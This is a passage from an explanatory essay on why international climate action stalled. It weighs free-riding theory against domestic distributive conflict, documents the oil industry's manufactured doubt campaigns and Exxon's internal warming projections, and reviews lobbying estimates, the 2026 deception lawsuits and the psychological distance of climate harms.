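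Border charges on carbon are meant to stop production from moving to countries without a carbon price. Nordhaus doubted that they would persuade many countries to join a climate agreement. They apply only to traded goods, and most emissions come from elsewhere. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in that electricity would barely affect its coal plants. Barrett expected the charges to help a country cut emissions without losing industry to its neighbours, but not to solve the free-riding problem.

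The deduction does create one incentive of the kind Nordhaus wanted, because a government that prices carbon at home keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up its own carbon market. But India calls the charge protectionist, and Russia opened a dispute over it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. If few countries follow Turkey, that will be only weak evidence against Nordhaus's club, because a country that ignores the charge loses only some sales of steel or cement, while the club would put a tariff on everything a non-member sold to its members.

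## The view that conflict within countries mattered more

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that distributive conflict, the political struggle within a country between those who gain and those who lose from a policy, mostly decides climate policy. They contend that models of free-riding leave out this conflict, and that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not a treaty restrains free-riders.

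The defeat of President Clinton's broad energy tax in 1993, before Kyoto, fits Aklin and Mildenberger's description. The House of Representatives passed the tax, but David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, refused to support it in the Senate. The party needed his vote in committee, and the Senate dropped the tax. The dispute was mainly over which American industries and regions would pay. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, limits on China's emissions might not have won Senate approval for the Kyoto Protocol, because American coal mines would still have faced much the same losses.

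### Why the losers organised first

A coal company, its miners and the town that depends on the mine all know what they would lose from a carbon tax, and they already have lobbyists, a union and a member of parliament. Most people who would benefit from a cooler climate would each gain a little, decades later, and many are not yet born. Some companies would profit much sooner, but in 1992 the solar industry was too small to lobby on the scale of the oil industry.

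In *Asset revaluation and the existential politics of climate change* (2021), Colgan, Green and Hale describe a contest between owners of assets that speed up warming, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that are vulnerable to it, such as coastal houses. Obstruction by the first group has so far been a large barrier to effective policy. As warming and climate policy advance, each group stands to lose some or all of the value of its assets. The balance of power between them can therefore change even if the treaties stay the same.

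Carbon-intensive industries have a further advantage, which Mildenberger calls "double representation." Their owners and managers have influence in right-wing parties, and their workers belong to unions that left-wing parties depend on, so the industries can have allies in government whichever side wins. A coal-state Democrat and a Republican sponsored the 1997 Senate resolution against a Kyoto-style treaty, and the main American union federation opposed the Kyoto Protocol, as did many employers. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against their own party's bill to cap emissions. The bill passed the House narrowly, and the Senate never voted on it.

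Double representation does not always prevent climate policy. Norway has a large oil industry and strong unions, and has taxed carbon dioxide since 1991, though it exempted much of its heavy industry. Industries with allies on both sides of politics may settle for a policy that costs them little.

### Three predictions and the record after Kyoto

Aklin and Mildenberger drew three strong predictions from free-riding theory. Each also has a weaker version, which is harder to refute.

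| Strong prediction | Weaker version | Evidence against the strong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Governments act only if institutions restrain free-riders | Such institutions make governments do more than they would alone | Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon dioxide by 1991, before any climate treaty |
| Governments act if others act, and hold back if others do | Other countries' policies have some influence | The EU legislated for a carbon market in 2003, when the United States had no national one |
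| If a pivotal country defects, others copy it | Its defection weakens what others do | The EU, Japan and Canada ratified Kyoto after the United States rejected it |

The American rejection of Kyoto in 2001 is the best test of the third prediction, because the United States produced over a third of the industrialised countries' emissions. The remaining governments agreed on most of the protocol's rules in Bonn that July. The EU and Japan ratified in mid-2002, and Canada followed that December. The EU passed its carbon market law in October 2003, when Russia had not yet ratified and the protocol might still have failed to take effect.

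Australia followed the United States in 2002, when John Howard's government announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Kevin Rudd's Labor government ratified it on its first day in office, in December 2007, while the United States was still outside. The change of government explains this reversal better than anything that happened abroad.

But the American exit did weaken the protocol. In late 2001 the other governments, which now needed Russia to ratify it, nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests. Compliance also became cheaper for the countries that stayed, because the largest likely buyer of emission allowances had left. When Japan refused new limits for the period after 2012, it complained that the United States and China had none.

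These facts count against the strong version of the copying claim but fit the weaker version quite well. Aklin and Mildenberger reply that the weaker version cannot be distinguished from distributive conflict. A government that softens its policy after a rival defects may be worried about free-riding, or it may be giving in to a domestic industry that cites the rival to argue for a softer policy.

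### What free-riding models actually predict

Aklin and Mildenberger's test works only if it starts from the right predictions. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, object that standard models imply neither reciprocity nor inaction in the absence of a treaty, so evidence against those two predictions does not show whether the models are right.

The models do allow for action without a treaty. In the ten-country coalition model, every country makes some cuts before any treaty exists, though free-riding makes those cuts too small.

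The models also do not imply reciprocity. If every tonne does the same harm, an outsider's best choice does not depend on what others do. If the benefit of further cuts shrinks as the total grows, an outsider does best to cut less when others cut more, and more when they cut less. Suppose that two countries each value one more unit of cuts at 12 minus the total already made, and that a country's next unit costs 4 when it has cut 4, 6 when it has cut 6, and so on. Acting separately, each cuts 4. If one then stops cutting, the other does best to increase its cut to 6. Europe's persistence after 2001 is therefore consistent with this model, which would even have allowed for greater European effort.

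The reply is convincing on those two points, but it does less to explain why some unilateral policies are so large. In 2020 Sweden's average carbon price was about $67 a tonne. Sweden has about 0.13% of the world's people. If a tonne of emissions does $190 of damage worldwide, and the damage is spread in proportion to population, Swedes suffer about 25 cents of it. Sweden shares a carbon market with the rest of the EU, but even the whole EU would suffer only about $11. Fuel taxes also raise revenue and reduce air pollution, which may explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that these benefits explain nearly all of it.

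The reply also leaves some predictions about Kyoto in place. In the coalition model, the remaining members reduce their efforts when one leaves, and in Nordhaus's simulations the Kyoto group collapsed completely. The ratifications of 2002 count against these predictions, but Canada's withdrawal and Japan's refusal of a second commitment period fit them better.

Disagreement within countries is also compatible with free-riding between them, as Melnick (2025) notes in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, citing Kennard and Schnakenberg. Coal companies and environmental groups may fight over how much a government values a tonne of avoided emissions, and the government may still ignore the benefit to foreigners. Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their view of the evidence in a rejoinder titled *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global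 Climate Politics* (2023).

### A test based on country size

To separate the theories, researchers need a prediction that follows from free-riding but not from distributive conflict. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) proposes one based on country size, measured by population. A government that counts only domestic damage sets its carbon price in proportion to its country's size. For two otherwise similar countries, the ratio of carbon prices should therefore equal the ratio of populations, whatever the exact costs and benefits. A government that counted damage worldwide would choose the same price regardless of its country's size.

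By this rule the American carbon price should have been about 2.6 times Japan's and 33 times Sweden's. In 2020 the average prices were $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden, the reverse of the predicted order. Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon price. They also found none among the 40 countries that had a price, after allowing for income, fossil fuel use, expected climate damage and other differences.

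This is the most direct evidence against free-riding as the main explanation, but it has gaps. Governments also cut emissions through subsidies and regulations, which a carbon price does not capture, and the United States relies heavily on both. With only 40 countries, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of country size. Houskeeper's undated draft, *Explaining National Variation in Climate Change Mitigation*, used emissions instead of prices and got the opposite result. It compared actual changes in emissions with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and found that a country's costs and benefits, combined with its size, strongly predicted the difference.

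People who work on climate policy tend to side with Aklin and Mildenberger. Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC, on the whole, rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle. Fewer of them gave a high rating to free-riding than to most of the other obstacles listed.

### Whether the public wants to match other countries

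Free-riding might still influence governments if their voters refuse to pay for climate policy unless other countries pay too. Many governments negotiate as if this were true. In 2010 the EU offered to cut emissions by 30% instead of 20% if others also acted, and more than 120 countries have made part of their Paris pledge conditional on foreign money or action.

Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested such offers on more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries. In one experiment, people read about a hypothetical pledge by another country to make a larger or smaller cut than they preferred for their own. Conditional pledges did not make them want larger cuts at home. Unconditional pledges did so slightly, but only when they exceeded the cut the person already wanted.

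In a second experiment, people chose which of two poorer countries should receive money and technology. They generally avoided choosing countries that combined a conditional pledge with little unconditional action, which is common in real negotiations. In a third experiment, people chose between possible pledges by their own government. In most countries they preferred unconditional cuts up to the level described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming, and favoured conditions only on cuts beyond that level.

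Earlier surveys gave mixed results. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting emissions only if others did. But Aklin and colleagues also cite a study of France, Germany, Britain and the United States that found people did want reciprocity, apparently out of a sense of fairness.

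The experiments make it hard to argue that voters force governments to wait for other countries to act before cutting emissions. They provide much less evidence about how governments decide, since governments hear from steelmakers as well as voters. Survey respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of their answers, and a person who favours unconditional cuts may still vote against a party that raises the price of petrol.

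### How other countries reacted when the United States left Paris

The American exits from the Paris Agreement provide another test of this view. If countries treat each other's emissions cuts as substitutes, they should do more when the United States promises less. If they copy a pivotal country that defects, they should do less. If domestic groups alone decide climate policy, other countries should not react at all.

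No other country left the Paris Agreement after Trump announced the first American exit in 2017. In September and October 2020, weeks before that exit took effect and with the American election still undecided, China, Japan and South Korea all announced net-zero emissions targets. According to the UN Development Coordination Office's *Achieving the Paris Agreement Goals* (2025), the first round of national pledges put the world on course for 3.7°C of warming, and by 2021 the second round had lowered this to 2.7°C, if governments fully carried it out. Some of that improvement came after Joe Biden's election, so not all of it shows countries acting despite an American exit.

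Melnick used a database of climate laws from nearly every country to compare lawmaking before and after the American elections of 2016 and 2020. After Trump's victory in 2016, other countries adopted slightly fewer laws, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. After Biden's in 2020, the chance that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about seven percentage points, against an average of about 12%. If countries treated American cuts as a substitute for their own, they should have passed more laws after 2016 and fewer after 2020. The 2020 estimate uses data from about four years on either side of the election, though, so it may also reflect other events, such as governments preparing new pledges in 2021 for the Glasgow summit.

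Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. When a country adopts an ambitious policy, it reveals that it expects clean energy to be profitable, which makes other countries more optimistic. But they are also tempted to leave the work to that country, and which effect is stronger depends on how their optimism compares with the risk of investing. Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, found a similar pattern in national pledges. Countries strengthened their pledges more at Glasgow if their closest political partners had made strong ones under the Paris Agreement. Neither a purely domestic theory nor a model in which one country's effort replaces another's predicts this.

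The second US exit is harder to interpret. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and Imperial College London's *COP30* (2025) described the pledges made by that November as far short of what the Paris goals require. By 24 November, 118 countries with 73% of the world's emissions had submitted pledges, according to the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper. Governments might have been responding to Washington, but their pledges were also late and weak before Trump returned. In *After COP30, What's Next for the UNFCCC* (2026), C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, judged that the 2025 conference would have been difficult even in better geopolitical conditions, because the talks were moving from writing rules to carrying them out.

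Better evidence would come from cases in which either domestic politics or foreign policies change, but not both. Australia's carbon price supports the domestic theory. Labor introduced it in 2012 and a conservative government abolished it in 2014, with no comparable change in other countries' policies. The opposite case, in which foreign policies change suddenly but the balance of interests at home does not, is harder to find because industries use foreign policies as arguments at home.

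### Penalties abroad or beneficiaries at home

If free-riding is the main obstacle, governments need to penalise countries that stay out, as Nordhaus's tariffs would. But if the main obstacle is distributive conflict, they need to change who gains and loses at home. They can subsidise industries that will later defend the policy, compensate miners, and delay the most expensive measures until the new industries have some political influence.

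The EU's carbon border charge is a weak tool against free-riding, but it looks better if conflict within countries matters more. If European governments mainly fear losing factories, a charge that protects those factories from untaxed imports removes a reason to oppose the carbon price. Schmidt and colleagues use this argument to favor border charges over trade sanctions.

Trade penalties can also work through domestic conflict. When Europe threatened tariffs on Florida citrus during the steel dispute of 2003, it gave growers a reason to oppose their own government's steel tariffs. A climate tariff might similarly lead exporters to support joining a climate agreement, but it might also help politicians who present climate policy as foreign coercion.

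The United States tried the domestic remedy on a large scale with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make the equipment. Much of the factory investment went to districts represented by Republicans, none of whom had voted for the law. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all its tax credits. In July 2025 Congress nevertheless ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, and only two House Republicans voted against the bill. Credits for batteries and nuclear power fared better. After three years, the new industries had enough influence to save part of the policy, but not the parts that Trump had campaigned against.

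## The view that organised doubt bought time for polluters

The industries that stood to lose from climate policy also worked to change public beliefs about the science. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to make a scientific finding look less certain than the people funding the effort know or have reason to think it is. Several historians and sociologists argue that fossil fuel companies funded much of an effort like this against climate science, and that it delayed climate policy by years or even decades.

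The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made the best-known case for this view in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They found the same few scientists disputing the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had run a research programme for a tobacco company. In 1984 he and two other physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend Ronald Reagan's missile shield, and five years later it turned to climate. Oreskes and Conway think these men acted less for money than from fear that environmental rules would lead to socialism.

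Tobacco companies had learned that they could delay regulation without offering a rival theory. They only had to keep the scientific question open, because governments would not regulate while they waited for proof. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote this line in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and see the same strategy in debates over AI.

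The sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 American think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that opposed climate policy, with a combined income of about $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of them also worked on other issues, so nobody knows how much they spent on climate. In a separate study of lobbying in Congress from 2000 to 2016, he found that utilities, fossil fuel companies and transport companies outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one.

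There is strong evidence about what the companies knew and what they said. The evidence that it changed policy is much thinner.

### What the oil companies knew

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, hired scientists at the Stanford Research Institute who warned it in 1968 that significant temperature changes were almost certain by 2000 if fossil fuel use kept growing. In 1979 API set up a task force on CO2 and climate. Its members from Exxon, Texaco and Standard Oil of Ohio met at LaGuardia Airport in New York on 29 February 1980 to hear a consultant, John Laurmann.

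Laurmann's slides survive with the American Petroleum Institute's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980). He assumed CO2 emissions would grow by 3% a year. At that rate, he expected 1°C of warming by 2005, which people would barely notice, and 2.5°C by 2038, with major economic consequences. By 2067 he expected 5°C and "globally catastrophic effects". Emissions have since grown at little more than half the rate he assumed, so his later dates are probably too early.

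Laurmann also told the task force that the error in climate models was "very large". New energy sources take decades to spread, and he saw "no leeway" for delay if that pattern held. But he said the case for immediate action depended on that condition and on how heavily one discounts future harm. The historian Benjamin Franta reports in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (2021) that Laurmann suggested prompt action was necessary, but leaves out those conditions. The companies had heard about a grave risk from an expert who was open about how uncertain it was.

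Some members of the task force seemed willing to consider acting on the problem. Bruce Bailey of Texaco proposed that the task force help develop ground rules for cleaning up fuels "as they relate to CO2 creation". Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too* takes this as a sign that members were open to sharing responsibility for emissions.

Exxon went further and made its own forecasts. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of these forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, mostly with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

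Supran and colleagues compared each of the 16 projections with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. Ten passed, meaning that the gap between the predicted and observed trends was small enough to be chance. Because a projection can also miss by assuming the wrong emissions, they then compared the warming with the change in how much heat greenhouse gases trap, and 12 of the 16 passed that test. On average the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from the same era.

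They also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. By the same measure, the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but other researchers can check the calculation against the original graphs.

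Much of this knowledge was never secret. Five of the 12 documents that contained projections were published papers, and the highest-scoring forecast appeared in a 1985 US Department of Energy volume. Exxon therefore knew about as much as the government did. Its knowledge matters a great deal for judging whether the company was honest, but does little to explain why governments with the same science failed to act.

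### What they told the public

In August 1980, six months after Laurmann's talk, API published *Two Energy Futures*, a booklet in favour of producing more coal, oil and gas. API acknowledged that "some scientists" expected CO2 to raise temperatures, but added that others, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, were "more sanguine". Franta checked the original article and found that Sagan and his co-authors had estimated that deforestation and spreading deserts might cool the earth by another 1°C by 2100, but had warned that this would only partly offset the warming from fossil fuels.

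In 1988 an Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. Supran and colleagues compared the company's later public statements with its own research.

| Question | What Exxon's scientists reported | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| How much would more CO2 matter? | 600 parts per million would bring about 1.3°C more warming than 450 (1982) | Nobody really knew, because the models "are not that good" (chief executive, 2015) |
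| When could scientists detect human-caused warming? | Around 2000, give or take five years (1979–1985) | Uncertainty still limited any judgement of the human role (2004) |
| Was an ice age coming? | No: CO2 would make the earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years (1977) | People in the 1970s had worried about global cooling (2001) |
| How much carbon could the world still burn and stay below 2°C? | Between 251 and 716 billion tonnes from 2015 to 2100 (studies from 1982 to 2005) | Nothing that Supran and colleagues could find |

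An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, from 2017, classified 187 documents. About 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused, while about 80% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the New York Times expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that many of the early pieces came from Mobil, a separate company until 1999, and that the study therefore compared one firm's research with another's advertising. Supran and Oreskes then analysed the companies separately and reported that each had misled the public. ExxonMobil still rejects that conclusion. But in 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist, Keith McCoy, who said, "Did we aggressively fight against some of the science? Yes." DeSmog's *In Their Own Words* (2021) reprints the remark.

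Companies mostly worked through groups with neutral names. The largest was the Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests ran from 1989 to 2002. Brulle writes that it contested the science, commissioned economic studies, ran advertising and lobbied politicians directly. According to a Georgetown University account, the coalition testified to a House subcommittee that there was "still substantial uncertainty" about human-caused warming. In an accompanying report, it claimed that some scientists expected the effects to be "neutral or beneficial".

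The coalition's technical advisers disagreed with its message. In a 1995 draft they wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", and that the sceptics' theories did not offer convincing arguments against it. The coalition dropped the passage on the sceptics before circulating the document. A year later it accused Ben Santer, the lead author of a key IPCC chapter, of improperly altering the text to remove doubts. Santer had revised the chapter after review, as IPCC procedures required.

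Donald Pearlman, a Washington lawyer who led another industry group, the Climate Council, advised Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates on how to slow the treaty talks and weaken the IPCC's conclusions. Oil exporters had their own reasons to do both, so his advice may have made them more effective without changing their aims.

After Kyoto, the American Petroleum Institute (API) convened a team from oil companies, a utility and several think tanks to plan a new campaign. In its draft of April 1998, the team wrote that victory would come when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science and journalists treat those uncertainties as conventional wisdom. The team planned to recruit scientists who were new to the debate and train them to speak to the press. The New York Times published details that month. It remains unclear how much of the plan the sponsors carried out.

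Four years later the pollster Frank Luntz gave similar advice to Republican politicians. He warned that the scientific debate was "closing" against them but had not yet closed, and told them to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue. He also preferred "climate change" to "global warming" because it sounded less frightening. In 2019 Luntz told a Senate committee that he had been wrong.

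Journalists helped this strategy by quoting both sides, which is fair in a dispute over taxes but misleads readers about a well-supported scientific finding. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) measured this in a random sample of 636 articles, drawn from 3,543 published between 1988 and 2002 in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal. About 53% of the sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it. Another 35% covered both views but emphasised the human role, and about 6% presented only the human role.

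The study covers four elite newspapers and does not measure what readers came to believe. Maxwell Boykoff found that American newspapers had largely stopped balancing the two views by 2006, but Congress still did not pass a limit on emissions.

### From "it is uncertain" to "it costs too much"

Industry groups had never relied on doubt alone. Franta's *Weaponizing Economics* (2022) describes consultants, mainly at Charles River Associates, whom the oil industry hired from the early 1990s to estimate what climate policies would cost. They generally counted a policy's costs but not the damage it would prevent, so almost any policy looked like a loss. API commissioned a study against President Clinton's energy tax in 1993, and consultants produced others against Kyoto and later bills in Congress. When Donald Trump announced the first American exit from the Paris Agreement in 2017, he quoted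 an estimate of 2.7 million lost jobs from a study that business groups had commissioned. The consultants who wrote that study had noted that they did not estimate the benefits of lower emissions.

These studies were misleading in a different way from API's remark about Sagan. Carbon limits do lead to job losses in coal regions, and an honest study would have reported them too.

In late 1997 the Global Climate Coalition and its allies spent about $13 million on advertisements against the coming Kyoto Protocol. Their slogan, "It's not global and it won't work", told voters that other countries must go first. Many of the same companies had supported the US Senate's demand that July for limits on developing countries. Some of what looks like free-riding between countries may therefore reflect an argument that domestic industries chose because it worked. It worked partly because Kyoto did set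 no limits for China or India.

President George W. Bush used all three messages in his March 2001 letter rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, so the later arguments had not replaced the earlier one. He objected that the protocol exempted most of the world and would seriously harm the American economy, and he referred to "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge".

Official doubt about climate science returned in July 2025, when the US Energy Department published a review by five researchers chosen by its secretary, Chris Wright. They accepted that CO2 warms the planet, but argued that the warming appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They added that American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal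 its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for regulating them.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied in over 400 pages. They accused the five of cherry-picking evidence and misrepresenting published research, and judged the review unfit to guide policy. In September the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. The EPA still repealed the finding in February 2026, basing its decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act rather than on the review.

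The Energy Department's review fits the definition of manufactured doubt only loosely. The five people who wrote it had argued similar positions under their own names for years, and nothing suggests that they privately believed otherwise. But the administration chose them over the much larger number of climate scientists who would have disagreed.

*Climate Obstruction: A Global Assessment* (2025), edited by Timmons Roberts and colleagues and written by more than a hundred scholars, treats denial as one tactic among many. It counts utilities, carmakers, meat producers, advertising agencies and governments among the obstructers. This broader definition gives a fuller account of how companies resist climate policy in countries where few people deny the science, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If every form of resistance counts as obstruction, researchers will find obstruction wherever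 policy is weak, and the theory becomes hard to distinguish from an explanation based on distributive conflict.

### Estimates of the effect

*The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) gives the most careful estimate of the effect of corporate influence. It studies the Waxman-Markey bill, the failed 2009 plan to cap American emissions. People could bet online on whether Congress would adopt such a cap. If a company's share price fell when the odds of a cap rose, investors expected the company to lose from it. Meng and Rode used these price movements to estimate each company's gain or loss, compared that with its lobbying spending, and used the results in a model of how lobbying affects a bill's chances.

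Firms on both sides of the bill lobbied, but those that expected to lose from it were more effective. Overall, lobbying reduced its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode estimated that this 13-point drop led to $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

That is a large effect from a single campaign, but most of the risk of failure didn't come from lobbying, since the bill had a 45% chance of failing without any. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of spreading doubt from that of other lobbying. A steel company that accepted the science and complained about its electricity costs counts the same as one that paid a think tank to dispute the temperature record.

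Merkley and Stecula examined whether organised doubt affected public opinion. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they analysed decades of American news coverage and found that organised sceptics appeared much less often than politicians. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they compared the coverage with opinion polls over time and ran a survey experiment. Republican voters seemed to become more sceptical in reaction to Democratic politicians who called for action. On this account, Al Gore unintentionally did more to polarise Republicans than the sceptic Fred Singer did.

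One reply is that the campaigns aimed at politicians as much as at newspaper readers. A senator who repeats a think tank's talking points appears in this kind of data as a party voice, and the Luntz memo shows how such points reached politicians. This reply has some force for Republican politicians, but it cannot explain a reaction against Democratic ones.

There is some direct evidence that lobbyists influenced President Bush. According to a State Department official's briefing notes for a June 2001 meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, he had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". But that line may have been flattery, and the Senate had made ratification nearly impossible before Bush took office.

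### Countries without a doubt campaign

If organised doubt caused most of the delay, countries with little of it should have acted sooner. Painter and Ashe (2012) compared newspapers in Brazil, Britain, China, France, India and the United States, and found that more than 80% of sceptics' appearances were in the British and American papers. Yet Britain adopted binding national limits on emissions in 2008, with only a handful of members of parliament opposed, and by 2019 had cut its emissions by more than 40% from 1990. American emissions in 2019 were about 2% above their 1990 level.

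Organised denial was weak in Japan, but the country's emissions in 2013 were about 10% above their 1990 level, after the Fukushima accident had led it to shut down its nuclear reactors. Japan's main business federation had openly opposed binding limits because of their cost. Norway's emissions in 2019 were close to their 1990 level despite its early carbon tax. These comparisons are crude, because Britain had North Sea gas to replace its coal, while Norway already got nearly all its electricity from dams and had fewer cheap cuts to make. But they show that a country can delay action without denying the science, and can act while people are still arguing about the science in its newspapers.

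The timing of the Noordwijk conference in November 1989 is a problem for this view. Ministers there failed to agree on a date for stabilising emissions when the Global Climate Coalition was only months old and the Marshall Institute had just begun to publish on climate. Doubt had some influence in Washington, where John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, distrusted climate models and the Marshall Institute's physicists briefed officials that year. But neither group is likely to have had much influence on Japan or the Soviet Union, which also opposed a date.

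The journalist Nathaniel Rich argued in 2018 that the failures of the 1980s could not be the industry's fault, because organised denial had not yet started. Franta cites the API's 1980 policy booklet against him, and it does show that the industry was misleading the public nine years before Noordwijk. But Franta does not show that the booklet changed any official's mind, and the passage seems unlikely to have delayed a treaty, since it is a single paragraph on page 80.

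The evidence best supports a narrower claim than advocates of this view usually make. Doubt probably mattered most in the United States between about 1990 and 2010, when it gave politicians who already feared the cost of climate policy a respectable reason to wait. American consent mattered so much to Kyoto that even a modest effect in Washington would have affected other countries. But the Senate's 1997 conditions concerned cost and developing countries, and senators could have voted for them while fully accepting the science.

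### The lawsuits in late 2026

American states, cities and counties are now suing oil companies over this history. The most important case reached the US Supreme Court on 5 October 2026. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 over local damage from climate change. The companies argue that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act rule out state-law claims over global emissions, and the Trump administration supports them (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). Boulder's lawyer replied that the case concerned deception, not emissions.

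Several justices doubted the constitutional argument, but Brett Kavanaugh pointed to a "wall of precedents" that limit what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. The court could also decide that it cannot hear the case yet, because the Colorado courts have not given a final judgment. Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the justices could split four to four, which would let Boulder's suit continue. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead.

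On 2 November 2026 Oregon judge Adele Ridenour allowed one of the largest of these suits to proceed, rejecting all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss it. The plaintiff, Multnomah County (2026), wants more than $51 billion from oil companies, API and others for harms that include the 2021 heatwave. Ridenour accepted the distinction Boulder had drawn. In her view, the county's claims arise from alleged misrepresentations and failures to warn, and emissions only help to explain how those caused harm.

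Lawsuits also bring new documents to light. Massachusetts is suing ExxonMobil for allegedly misleading consumers. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the state's court filings contain previously undisclosed records of the company's internal deliberations. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026), which is hostile to the company, quotes sworn testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist in its former algae fuel programme. Weissman called the claims in a press release about the fuel "patently false" and said he had told the company so. A court ruling that agreed with him would be evidence about recent green advertising, not about the campaigns of the 1990s.

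ExxonMobil won a related trial in 2019, when a New York judge found that the state had failed to prove that the company misled investors about how it accounted for the future cost of climate rules. The deception suits are harder to prove. To win damages, Multnomah County will have to show that the companies' statements increased the use of fossil fuels, and that the extra emissions contributed to the damage in Oregon.

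## The view that the threat felt too distant to hold public attention

Many people who accepted the science did not press their governments to act, and several psychologists and political scientists think this explains more of the delay than organised doubt does. They argue that people notice climate change, worry about it for a while and then set it aside for something more urgent. Politicians respond to what voters are thinking about, so they promise action when attention is high and neglect those promises when it falls.

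### Costs now, harm later

A driver pays a fuel tax today to prevent warming that would come decades later and mostly in other countries. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of French protesters in yellow vests blocked roads over a planned rise in fuel taxes, and the government dropped it within three weeks.

The harm from climate change is also hard to trace to particular victims. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *It reads like satire* (2026) quotes a Spanish newspaper report of 203 deaths linked to high temperatures in five days that June. Climate change made the heatwave hotter, so it probably killed some of those people, but nobody can say which ones. *Experiencing a Severe Weather Event Increases Concern About Climate Change* (Bergquist, Nilsson and Schultz, 2019) describes the danger as abstract, large and slow, unlike the immediate threats that humans are adapted to deal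 with.

Psychologists call this sense of remoteness "psychological distance". The evidence that it holds back action is weaker than campaigners often assume. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed the research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and found that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. People who see it as distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer does not reliably increase action.

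Distance was probably a bigger obstacle in the 1990s than it is now. In 1997 only 25% of Americans expected global warming to threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime. The share rose to 40% in 2008 (Gallup, *Little Increase in Americans' Global Warming Worries*, 2008) and was 45% in March 2026 (Gallup, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*). YouGov (2026) found in February that nearly half expected to live through catastrophic effects. The view therefore has to rest on a different claim, that people can believe a threat is close and still give it little weight when they vote.

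### Concern without salience

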